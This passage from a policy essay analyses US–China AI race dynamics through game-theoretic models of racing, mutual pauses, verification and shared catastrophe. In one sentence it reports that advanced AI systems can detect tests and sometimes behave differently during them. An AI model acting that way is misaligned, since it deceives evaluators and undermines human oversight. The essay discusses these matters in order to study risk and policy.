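Racing has a drawback for the United States whether or not China can steal American research. If China can steal it, China can keep up, and the United States gains little by going faster. If not, China has more reason to use force.

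Loss of control is also more likely if superintelligence gives one state a decisive military advantage. With gradual progress, other states would have time to catch up or interfere, so an advantage large enough to defeat every rival probably requires a very rapid jump in ability. Such a jump would leave developers less time to work out how to control the system. Losing control would also do more harm, because the system could defeat its owner's army as well as those of its rivals.

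Even a system that obeyed its operators could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. To prevent this, the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could work out how to do this in a secret and hurried project.

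This argument is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, whose case for racing relies on the same decisive advantage that makes all three dangers worse. The claim about war is the least certain part, because China might accept the risk of domination rather than attack a nuclear power. Someone who expects a smaller advantage can also reject much of the argument, but then has less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman do not claim that a country should always stop alone. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considered these outcomes equally bad would go ahead. Changing its decision would require making China less likely to build superintelligence.

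### When holding back makes sense

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

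Let p be the chance that the rival is holding back. The expected values are:

Hold back: 10 × p

Race: 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better if p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say verification could be far from perfect.

But the result depends on how bad it is for a state to pause alone. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, a state should pause only if it is more than 86 per cent confident that its rival is pausing too. A government that dreads domination will therefore want much stronger evidence that its rival is pausing, even if it agrees that a mutual pause would be best.

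Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with a trust dilemma, but they start from the racers' own view and change it one step at a time. Their numbers show how a state would rank the outcomes, and they warn against reading much more into the numbers.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The racers' view** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Racing is more dangerous** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
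| **Winning may not bring dominance** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooperation brings benefits of its own** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Their case for the first change is that racing increases several independent risks. Besides AI that pursues its own goals, they list misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines through competition. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of these risks. Reducing many of the others requires laws, agreements and institutional changes, which take time.

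Racing also makes the technical problem harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. They are replying to researchers who say that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because they need more advanced systems to study. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competitive pressure keeps developers from stopping when they find one.

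Dominance may require a very large lead, which lowers the value of racing alone. For example, a country whose AI has reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Rivals could keep the gap small by stealing models or sabotaging the leader. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger gap, but it would also reduce the chance that anyone remained in control to use that lead.

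After these two changes, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. The conclusion therefore depends on the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of cooperating on safety and reducing the risk of war. They could have reached it before adding these benefits, because a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If this lowers the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back.

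Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think governments could make such cooperation work with inspections and severe penalties for cheating, such as economic sanctions. They think threatening sabotage might also slow a rival down, but only temporarily, and they are unsure whether it is worth the risk of war. The delay could give governments time to reach an agreement, or the threats could create so much hostility that they never reach one.

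They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. This weakens their reply to people who think China's effort is inevitable. They answer that no country is certain to race, and that American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely.

Both arguments also depend on governments recognising the dangers. A president who thinks that loss of control won't happen may see racing alone as the best outcome, and then has the same incentives as a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Better evidence about the risks could therefore help bring about a pause as much as better inspections would.

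### Whether a pause is unilateral disarmament

Critics often compare stopping AI development to disarming while an enemy keeps its weapons. The objection is reasonable for some proposals but not others.

| Proposal | Can a rival state carry on? | Closest nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **One company delays a model** | Yes, and so can other companies in the same country | None |
| **One state stops** | Yes | Ending an arms build-up alone |
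| **The United States and China stop under inspection** | Only by cheating | Mutual arms control |
| **A worldwide ban until safety is shown** | Only by cheating or refusing to join | A global ban on nuclear weapons |

The objection has little force against a mutual pause because the rival has to stop too. Hardin made the same point about mutual disarmament. Amodei's condition is meant to rule out a one-sided pause. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a general prohibition, not for American restraint alone.

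Even a state that paused AI development alone would give up less than it would under the nuclear disarmament that Kavka and McMahan discussed. It would keep its nuclear weapons, its chips, its researchers and the AI it already had. It could start again if it saw a rival pulling ahead, whereas a country that had dismantled its arsenal would have to rebuild it, perhaps under threat of attack.

This is less reassuring if an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months. The state might restart too late, and its nuclear weapons might no longer protect it. So the comparison with disarmament is fairest if one state stops alone, its rival is close behind, and superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent. Fearon's doubts that superintelligence could do this are also reasons to doubt the objection.

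### Whether anyone could detect cheating

A mutual pause still depends on knowing whether the other side has stopped. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that they endanger its security. This is easiest when the banned technology is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and is not already part of the country's economy and armed forces.

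AI in general fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would pass them. In 2024 they expected it to need enormous new data centres visible to satellites. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks. They acknowledged that verification would become harder if developers could train such a system with much less computing power or across many sites.

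Counting a country's chips could lead someone to misjudge how advanced its AI is, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reason to think that this is already a serious problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power it used.

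A fixed limit on the size of training runs would also become weaker every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, so inspectors would have to look for a training run one thirty-sixth as large.

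However, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A pause that restricted research as well as large training runs could slow the algorithmic progress that makes cheating easier. This is an advantage of Dean and Larsen's plan, which tracks what companies use their computing power for.

Under that plan, companies would record every job their chips run, and auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That would be enough to detect a company that ignored the rules, but 6 per cent of a very large company's computing power could still support a sizeable secret project.

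Kaplan considers another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Pachocki suggested using it to set the common limits. Pretraining loss tracks a model's underlying ability more directly than the number of chips does, but it does not measure what the model learns in later training, so a developer could keep to the limit and still make its models more capable. Kaplan wants to work with other laboratories on such measures but says a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss.

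Inspectors would also need access that companies are reluctant to give. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators see much of what its own risk assessors see. It also proposes to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A similar arrangement might let a trusted inspector tell China whether an American company was obeying a treaty without revealing the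 company's methods. But much of the evidence removed from METR's report had several plausible interpretations, so China would have to trust the inspector's judgement as well as their honesty.

All these examples involve American companies that agreed to cooperate or might do so. They provide little evidence about whether inspectors could find a secret government project in either country.

A pause could be worthwhile even if some cheating went undetected. In the invented figures used earlier for racing, a rival that built superintelligence had a 30 per cent chance of losing control of it and, if it kept control, a 50 per cent chance of lasting domination. Suppose that under a mutual pause the rival has a 10 per cent chance of cheating and succeeding.

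| | Loss of control | Rival domination |
|---|---|---|
| **Race with a long lead** | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| **Mutual pause, 10% chance of successful cheating** | 3% | 3.5% |

The pause carries the same risk of domination as racing with a long lead, and less than a fifth of the risk of losing control. The total risk of disaster is lower under the pause if the chance of successful cheating is below about 31 per cent. But these figures cover only the pause itself. When it ends, each state has to choose again, and the long-term benefit depends on what researchers have learned by then.

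Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely be necessary, because states that understood the dangers would not want to cheat. Yudkowsky is less confident, and wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. A pause that depended on such threats would carry many of the same risks as MAIM, but inspections and an agreed rule would make it clearer what counted as a violation.

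### What Rendall and colleagues recommend

Matthew Rendall, who has written on the ethics and history of nuclear deterrence, is more cautious about a lasting moratorium. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race. But they doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between the two governments might not restrain the least careful developer for long.

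They argue that the United States should instead work on safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking China into a race. Some of this could work without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence either, so each has a reason to share ways of preventing it.

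The comparison is useful, but AI safety is harder to separate from AI's military value. A lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful, while a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably could also make it a better weapon, so a government might hesitate to share its best safety work. It would lose little by sharing methods for detecting deception or testing for dangerous behaviour, and the benefits would not depend on anyone agreeing to a pause.

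Shared research is a weaker protection than a pause if superintelligence turns out to be very hard to control. Rendall and colleagues propose measures that could make a race less likely and superintelligence safer, but these would not guarantee that researchers learned how to control it before somebody built it. A temporary pause could give them some of the time they need, even if better algorithms eventually made the pause unenforceable.

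### The cost of delay

Stopping AI would also delay whatever good it could do. Giving up nuclear weapons does not require giving up comparable benefits, because a country that dismantles its warheads can keep its power stations and nuclear medicine. But the abilities that make superintelligence dangerous might also cure diseases and slow ageing, so people the technology would have saved could die during a pause.

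About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 30 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people now alive, and treating every death as equally bad, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than:

30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

To be justified, a ten-year pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence by almost 4 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 20 per cent might easily expect a decade of research to achieve this. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent could not accept a ten-year pause on these grounds, because the pause could reduce the risk by at most 1 percentage point.

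The case for delay is stronger if future generations count. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because an enormous number of people might live if humanity spread through space. Many people will find it hard to accept that those possible lives should count for so much against sick people who need help now. But they can reject Bostrom's conclusion and still think, for the reasons McMahan gave, that extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

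What a pause would sacrifice also depends on what it stops. Most of these proposals would let people keep using existing AI, and Katzke and Futerman would allow the development of more specialised systems, including many for medicine. They add that a race could take resources away from medical research. A pause would still delay the benefits that only superintelligence could bring.

A permanent pause would be a different matter. Governments sometimes lift restrictions on research. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety guidelines within a few years. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on extending the life of its nuclear power stations, and then decided to close them all.

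A ban that lasts until superintelligence is shown to be safe could easily become permanent, because nobody knows what evidence would show this. Rendall and colleagues point out that advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Good results would then be weak evidence of how a system would behave outside the test. Pachocki's approach has an advantage here, since a laboratory could move up a step each time it met an agreed standard.

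A very long pause would also become more intrusive. If the computing power needed to build dangerous AI kept falling, governments would eventually have to watch ordinary companies and perhaps individuals. Worldwide surveillance could turn into a lasting tyranny, which many supporters of racing want to prevent. Ending the pause might be dangerous too. If chips had piled up in the meantime, developers could use them all at once and make several years' progress in a few months.

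These are good reasons to prefer a pause with regular reviews and a gradual way out. They are weaker reasons to refuse any pause, because people can lift a ban that has lasted too long but cannot reverse extinction.

### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks are specifically about systems far more capable than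 people.

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech before the next summit that he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. He also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

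Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

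The incident channel could help prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding, as the Cold War hotline was meant to. If developers in one country lost control of a system, their government could also use it to warn the other before the system spread. But the channel does not limit what either country may build, and a mutual pause would need both a limit and a way to check that each side was keeping to it.

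## Whether a catastrophe that hits everyone restrains rivals

Inspections can support a mutual pause only if each government would rather have both countries stop than win the race alone. The Cold War gives some reason to think fear could produce this preference. On the usual account, each superpower refrained from attacking because a nuclear war would have destroyed it too. Losing control of superintelligence would also be a disaster for the country that built it, but researchers who have modelled the AI race disagree about whether that danger would restrain rival governments. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens to a state that waits.

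### How the cost of catastrophe cancels

David Tan, who works on financial economics, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared catastrophe gives a state no reason to hold back, however terrible it would be. The paper dates from December 2025, and Tan revised it in May 2026. It concerns two states that are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. If its system is safe, it wins a prize, V, and the other state gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Let p be the chance that the system is safe. The expected values are:

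Deploy first: (p × V) − ((1 − p) × D) − I

Let the rival deploy first: −((1 − p) × D)

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cannot affect which is larger. Deploying first is better whenever p × V is greater than I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the prize is worth 100, a state loses 10 by deploying and 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. The state expects to lose 460 if it deploys first and 500 if it lets its rival go first, so deploying is better by 40. If it would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, the expected losses rise to 960 and 1,000, and deploying is still better by 40.

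On the original figures, a state would deploy first for any prize worth more than 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. But the prize would have to be much larger before deploying left the state better off than if nobody deployed:

(10 + (0.5 × 1,000)) ÷ 0.5 = 1,020

If the prize is worth between 20 and 1,020, each state has a reason to deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the range, because the upper limit rises and the lower limit stays the same.

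Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Let p now be the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D the cost of retaliation. A state that waits keeps the peace and gets 0, so striking is worthwhile only if:

V > (I + ((1 − p) × D)) ÷ p

With the same figures, the prize would have to be worth more than 1,020, or more than 2,020 if retaliation were twice as bad. If the rival protected its weapons so well that a strike had only a 5 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 19,200. The prospect of ruin therefore restrains a nuclear state, and the worse the ruin would be, the stronger the restraint.

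The same formula gives the upper limit of the suicide region. The two cases differ only in what a state gets by waiting, which is safety in the nuclear case and an equal share of the danger in the AI case. In a version of the argument written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone and "is merely a baseline condition".

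### What the cancellation depends on

Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy, because the race is already under way and each state should expect its rival to keep accelerating. The comparison therefore leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which a state choosing between losses of 460 and 500 would much prefer.

That might be true just before the end of a race, but nuclear deterrence can also fail in the last minutes of a crisis. A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates this with invented payoffs. A nuclear state gets −2 if it attacks a peaceful rival, because the rival retaliates, and 0 if it refrains. But if it expects the rival to attack anyway, it gets −4 by attacking and −5 by refraining, because its own attack would destroy some of the weapons aimed at it. So Tan compares nuclear states that expect peace with AI states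 that expect the worst. In either situation, states are easier to restrain if they are confident that waiting won't let the rival act first.

Tan also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys, even though elsewhere in the model more time for safety research makes a system safer. Tan compares leading with following at a single moment, so the extra time doesn't affect the choice.

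Suppose instead that the rival needs another year, and that its system would then have a 60 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying now still has an expected loss of 460, but waiting has an expected loss of only 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. The lowest prize for which a state would deploy becomes:

(cost of deploying + (fall in risk from waiting × cost of catastrophe)) ÷ chance of safety now

On these figures it is (10 + (0.1 × 1,000)) ÷ 0.5 = 220, compared with 20 before. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the result would be 420. A worse catastrophe now makes states more cautious, as it does in the nuclear case, even though it would still hit both equally.

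Waiting does not always reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a powerful system from the danger of training a more powerful one. If safety research makes no progress, going slowly only prolongs exposure to the dangerous systems that already exist.

A difference in safety can also make a race worse. If a state believes that its own system would have a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent, then deploying first reduces the expected harm from catastrophe by 100. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would go first even if the prize were worth nothing, and a worse catastrophe would make it more eager to do so. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all justified joining the race partly by claiming that they would handle AI more responsibly than others. Aschenbrenner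 made a similar argument for an American victory. Both sides in a race can believe that they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

A larger share for the loser would also weaken the incentive to race. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the lowest prize worth racing for would rise from 20 to 40, and if the two states split it equally, neither would have any reason to go first. Tan proposes agreements to share the benefits. On the figures used here, such an agreement would have to give the loser about 49.5 per cent of the prize to stop states from deploying before it was worthwhile for the two of them together. It is hard to see who could enforce this on a state with superintelligence. But if nuclear deterrence survives, as Fearon expects, the loser would keep its independence without needing anyone's permission, which would make losing less frightening.

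Tan's other proposal is to make anyone who deploys an uncertified system forfeit money deposited in advance. To remove the incentive to race, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each state, which Tan concedes no government could pay. A smaller deposit could still discourage a company, but a government would first have to agree to let someone else hold its money.

### When the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma

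In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. The name comes from a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to betray the other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the game in 1950.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when an AI race has this structure. Two countries each choose between developing AGI carefully and accelerating, and one of them gets there first. The winner receives A and the other country B. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost, c, on both.

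Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 per cent. The expected payoffs to one country are:

| | Both careful | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared cost of 10** | 60 | 74 | 50 | 26 |
| **Shared cost of 30** | 60 | 54 | 30 | 6 |

When the shared cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 30, accelerating is better only if the rival accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and others call it a stag hunt or a trust game. Katzke and Futerman mean much the same by a trust dilemma. Both countries being careful is now a stable outcome, because neither gains by departing from it alone, but so is both accelerating. The change comes when the shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating against a careful rival:

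(0.5 − x) × (A − B) = 0.3 × 80 = 24

Tan's cancellation also appears in this model. If the rival accelerates, the country suffers the shared cost whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 24 however large that cost is. A big enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable, but it gives a country no reason to hold back while its rival accelerates.

This follows from the assumption that one country's acceleration is as dangerous as two countries'. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change without that assumption. Suppose the shared loss is 30 if one country accelerates and 60 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates then gets 6 by being careful and 0 by accelerating. Being careful is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other.

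Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while the cancellation effect concerns states already racing. This explains part of the difference, but countries can make new choices during a race. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI, where countries earn something from their AI in the meantime. With a shared loss of 10, acceleration earns 14 more than careful development in the round when AGI arrives. For restraint to be stable, careful development must earn about 1.6 more per round than acceleration if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, and 14 more if it is 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore much harder to sustain when acceleration looks profitable and AGI looks close.

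*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* puts the threshold in terms of probability. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it alone, it either wins or loses control. Racing alone is then worse than a mutual pause if the chance of losing control is above:

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of losing control)

The threshold is 10 per cent if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that the nuclear comparison fails because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building AGI and "firing" it would be the same action. Ash thinks deterrence would therefore work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 per cent.

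The calculation is a good answer to the claim about 50 per cent. But Ash, like Aschenbrenner, also doubts that a country that stopped could respond in time if its rival cheated. Showing that both countries might prefer to stop does not resolve that doubt.

### Four strategic worlds

Edward Roussel and colleagues allow for a state that would hold back alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, published in May 2026, they describe two states that each choose to race or to pause, and use five variables:

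- **The capability gap** is how far one state is ahead. It is zero if they are equal.
- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control, C,** compares the catastrophe with a safe victory, which has a value of 1.
- **Technological uncertainty** determines how reliably the state with the greater capability wins. At low values, even a small advantage is usually decisive.
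- **The level of safety** is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

Racing also makes a state faster. Roussel and colleagues divide the risk from racing, r, by technological uncertainty to get a speed boost, B. With a risk of 0.15 and uncertainty of 0.1, B is 1.5, which multiplies a racer's odds of beating a pausing rival by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If the two states start equal, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 82 per cent.

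Each state has two thresholds. Let L be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. It will pause if its rival pauses once:

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^−B) × L − 1

It will pause even if its rival races once:

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W ÷ r) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

For equal rivals in a race where the winner takes everything, W is 1 and L is 0.5. The thresholds are:

(1 ÷ 0.15) × (1 − 0.223) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

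(0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (4.48 − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9

A state will therefore join a mutual pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, but it will pause alone only if losing control would be about 8.9 times as bad.

| | Chance that this state wins safely | Chance that someone loses control |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50% | 0% |
| **Race while the rival pauses** | 69.5% | 12.3% |
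| **Pause while the rival races** | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| **Both race** | 42.5% | 15% |

A state that joins its rival in a pause gives up 19.5 percentage points of its chance of winning safely but eliminates a 12.3 per cent risk of catastrophe. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even ratio of 1.6, the same kind of ratio that applied to deterrence and disarmament. A state that pauses alone gives up 24.3 points and reduces the risk by only 2.7 points, because the racing rival will probably win and may then lose control itself. The break-even ratio for pausing alone is about 8.9.

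The cost of losing control determines which of four "worlds" the states are in:

- In **Preemption**, both race. For equal rivals, this happens if the cost is below 1.6.
- In **Trust**, both would rather pause together than race, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe, and for equal rivals it covers costs from 1.6 to 8.9.
- In **Safe Harmony**, both pause. For equal rivals, this requires a cost above 8.9.
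- In **Subversion**, the leading state pauses while the state behind it races to catch up.

A clear lead can either help or prevent a mutual pause. Subversion can occur only if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It will pause alone if the harm from losing control is more than about 1.4 times the value of the prize, because it has a good chance of winning anyway. The laggard won't join it unless the harm is at least 3.6 times the prize. If the harm is twice the prize, the leader pauses and the laggard races. If it is five times the prize, both pause, and no trust is necessary because the laggard knows that the leader will pause in any case.

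The figures for losing control measure how much worse it would be than losing a winner-takes-all race, which the scale sets at zero. An official who thought domination was as bad as extinction would therefore put the figure at 0, and would race. If winning would only preserve a country's present position, the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 mean that extinction must be about 2.6 times as bad as domination before the country joins a pause, and 9.9 times as bad before it pauses alone. Even 9.9 is not very high for anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than domination.

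If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for equal rivals fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling technological uncertainty to 0.2 reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed is then a much less reliable advantage.

The model assumes that somebody always builds superintelligence in the end but that a state that pauses never loses control of it, which favours a pause. If a paused project still carried a 5 per cent risk of losing control, and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the threshold for joining a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

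### What happens if racing is more dangerous

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a more dangerous race makes states more willing to stop together but less willing to stop alone. The last two columns of this table change one assumption by keeping the racer's speed boost at 1.5 at every level of risk.

| Risk from racing | Joins a pause | Pauses alone | Joins a pause, same speed boost | Pauses alone, same speed boost |
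|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 3.8 | 4.2 | 38 | 171 |
| **15%** | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **50%** | About 0 | 73 | Below 0 | 0.7 |

The original thresholds move in opposite directions because the same number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. With a 1 per cent risk, a racer is barely faster than a pausing rival and beats it only 52.5 per cent of the time. Racing while the rival pauses therefore brings little gain and little risk, so the two thresholds are close together.

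If a state that wins by racing has a 50 per cent risk of losing control of its AI, it beats a pausing rival 99.3 per cent of the time but loses control in half of those cases. Its chance of a safe victory is then slightly below the 50 per cent it would have had in a mutual pause, so racing against a pausing rival makes no sense even if losing control is no worse than being dominated by the rival. But if the rival is already racing, pausing is almost useless, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 50 to 49.7 per cent and cuts the pausing state's chance of a safe victory from 25 per cent to less than 1.

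The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that taking more risk makes a racer faster. If racers instead gain the same speed whatever the risk, as in the last two columns, both thresholds fall as racing becomes more dangerous. At a 50 per cent risk, a state would pause alone even if it would lose less in the catastrophe than it would gain from the prize. The threshold of 73 is for a case where taking greater risks also makes victory over a careful rival almost certain, so it gives no reason to think that greater danger by itself makes states more reckless.

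Dangerous choices differ in how much time they save. Skipping tests can save months, while leaving a model's weights poorly protected may save very little. Treating speed and danger as separate variables would be more realistic, and would let governments see which precautions reduce risk most for each month of delay.

### When the leader can slow the race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a state's own restraint a larger effect. They model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI development can at its fastest. Disaster is possible only while the most capable system is ahead of what safety research can handle. A leader that pauses therefore reduces the danger for everyone until its rival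 catches up.

If the risk of catastrophe is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, the companies may either race or limit development to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the risk is high, it is no longer stable for both companies to race forever, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, raising the speed of safety research from half of top development speed to nine-tenths cuts the risk needed to sustain restraint by four-fifths.

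Fudenberg and Koh find that the prospect of shared disaster can restrain rivals, much as it does in nuclear deterrence. But the companies in their model earn more as their systems improve, and no single advance lets one company win everything. A state that expects the leader to gain permanent power will be less willing to let its rival catch up.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. At intermediate risk, the companies can keep pace with safety research only if each discovers the other's progress soon enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a similar limit for agreements between countries. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project could reach the frontier faster each year, and a treaty that was safe at first could become unsafe even if nobody had cheated.

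In Gan's model of three competing companies, fear of catastrophe restrains them, but competition for the prize of being first outweighs it. A catastrophe destroys all three businesses, but each company counts only its own loss. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate the programming of new AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 per cent. Removing the prize for being first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between these outcomes, even though each company still counts only its own loss.

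The companies' starting speed and the 75 per cent risk come from an illustrative scenario, so the exact results mean little. But the comparison suggests that governments could do more by reducing the rewards of winning than by reminding companies of a danger they already fear. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race.

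### What would show which model is right

The models differ most over how much a state can reduce the danger by holding back when its rival does not.

| | Effect of holding back while the rival races | Can a worse catastrophe make a state hold back alone? | Can both hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tan** | None | No | Unlikely once a race is under way |
| **Abraham and colleagues** | None | No | Yes, if the shared cost is high enough |
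| **Roussel and colleagues** | Slightly less risk | Yes, if the cost is very high | Yes |
| **Fudenberg and Koh** | Less risk until the rival catches up | Yes, if it leads and the risk is high | Yes, if the risk is high enough |

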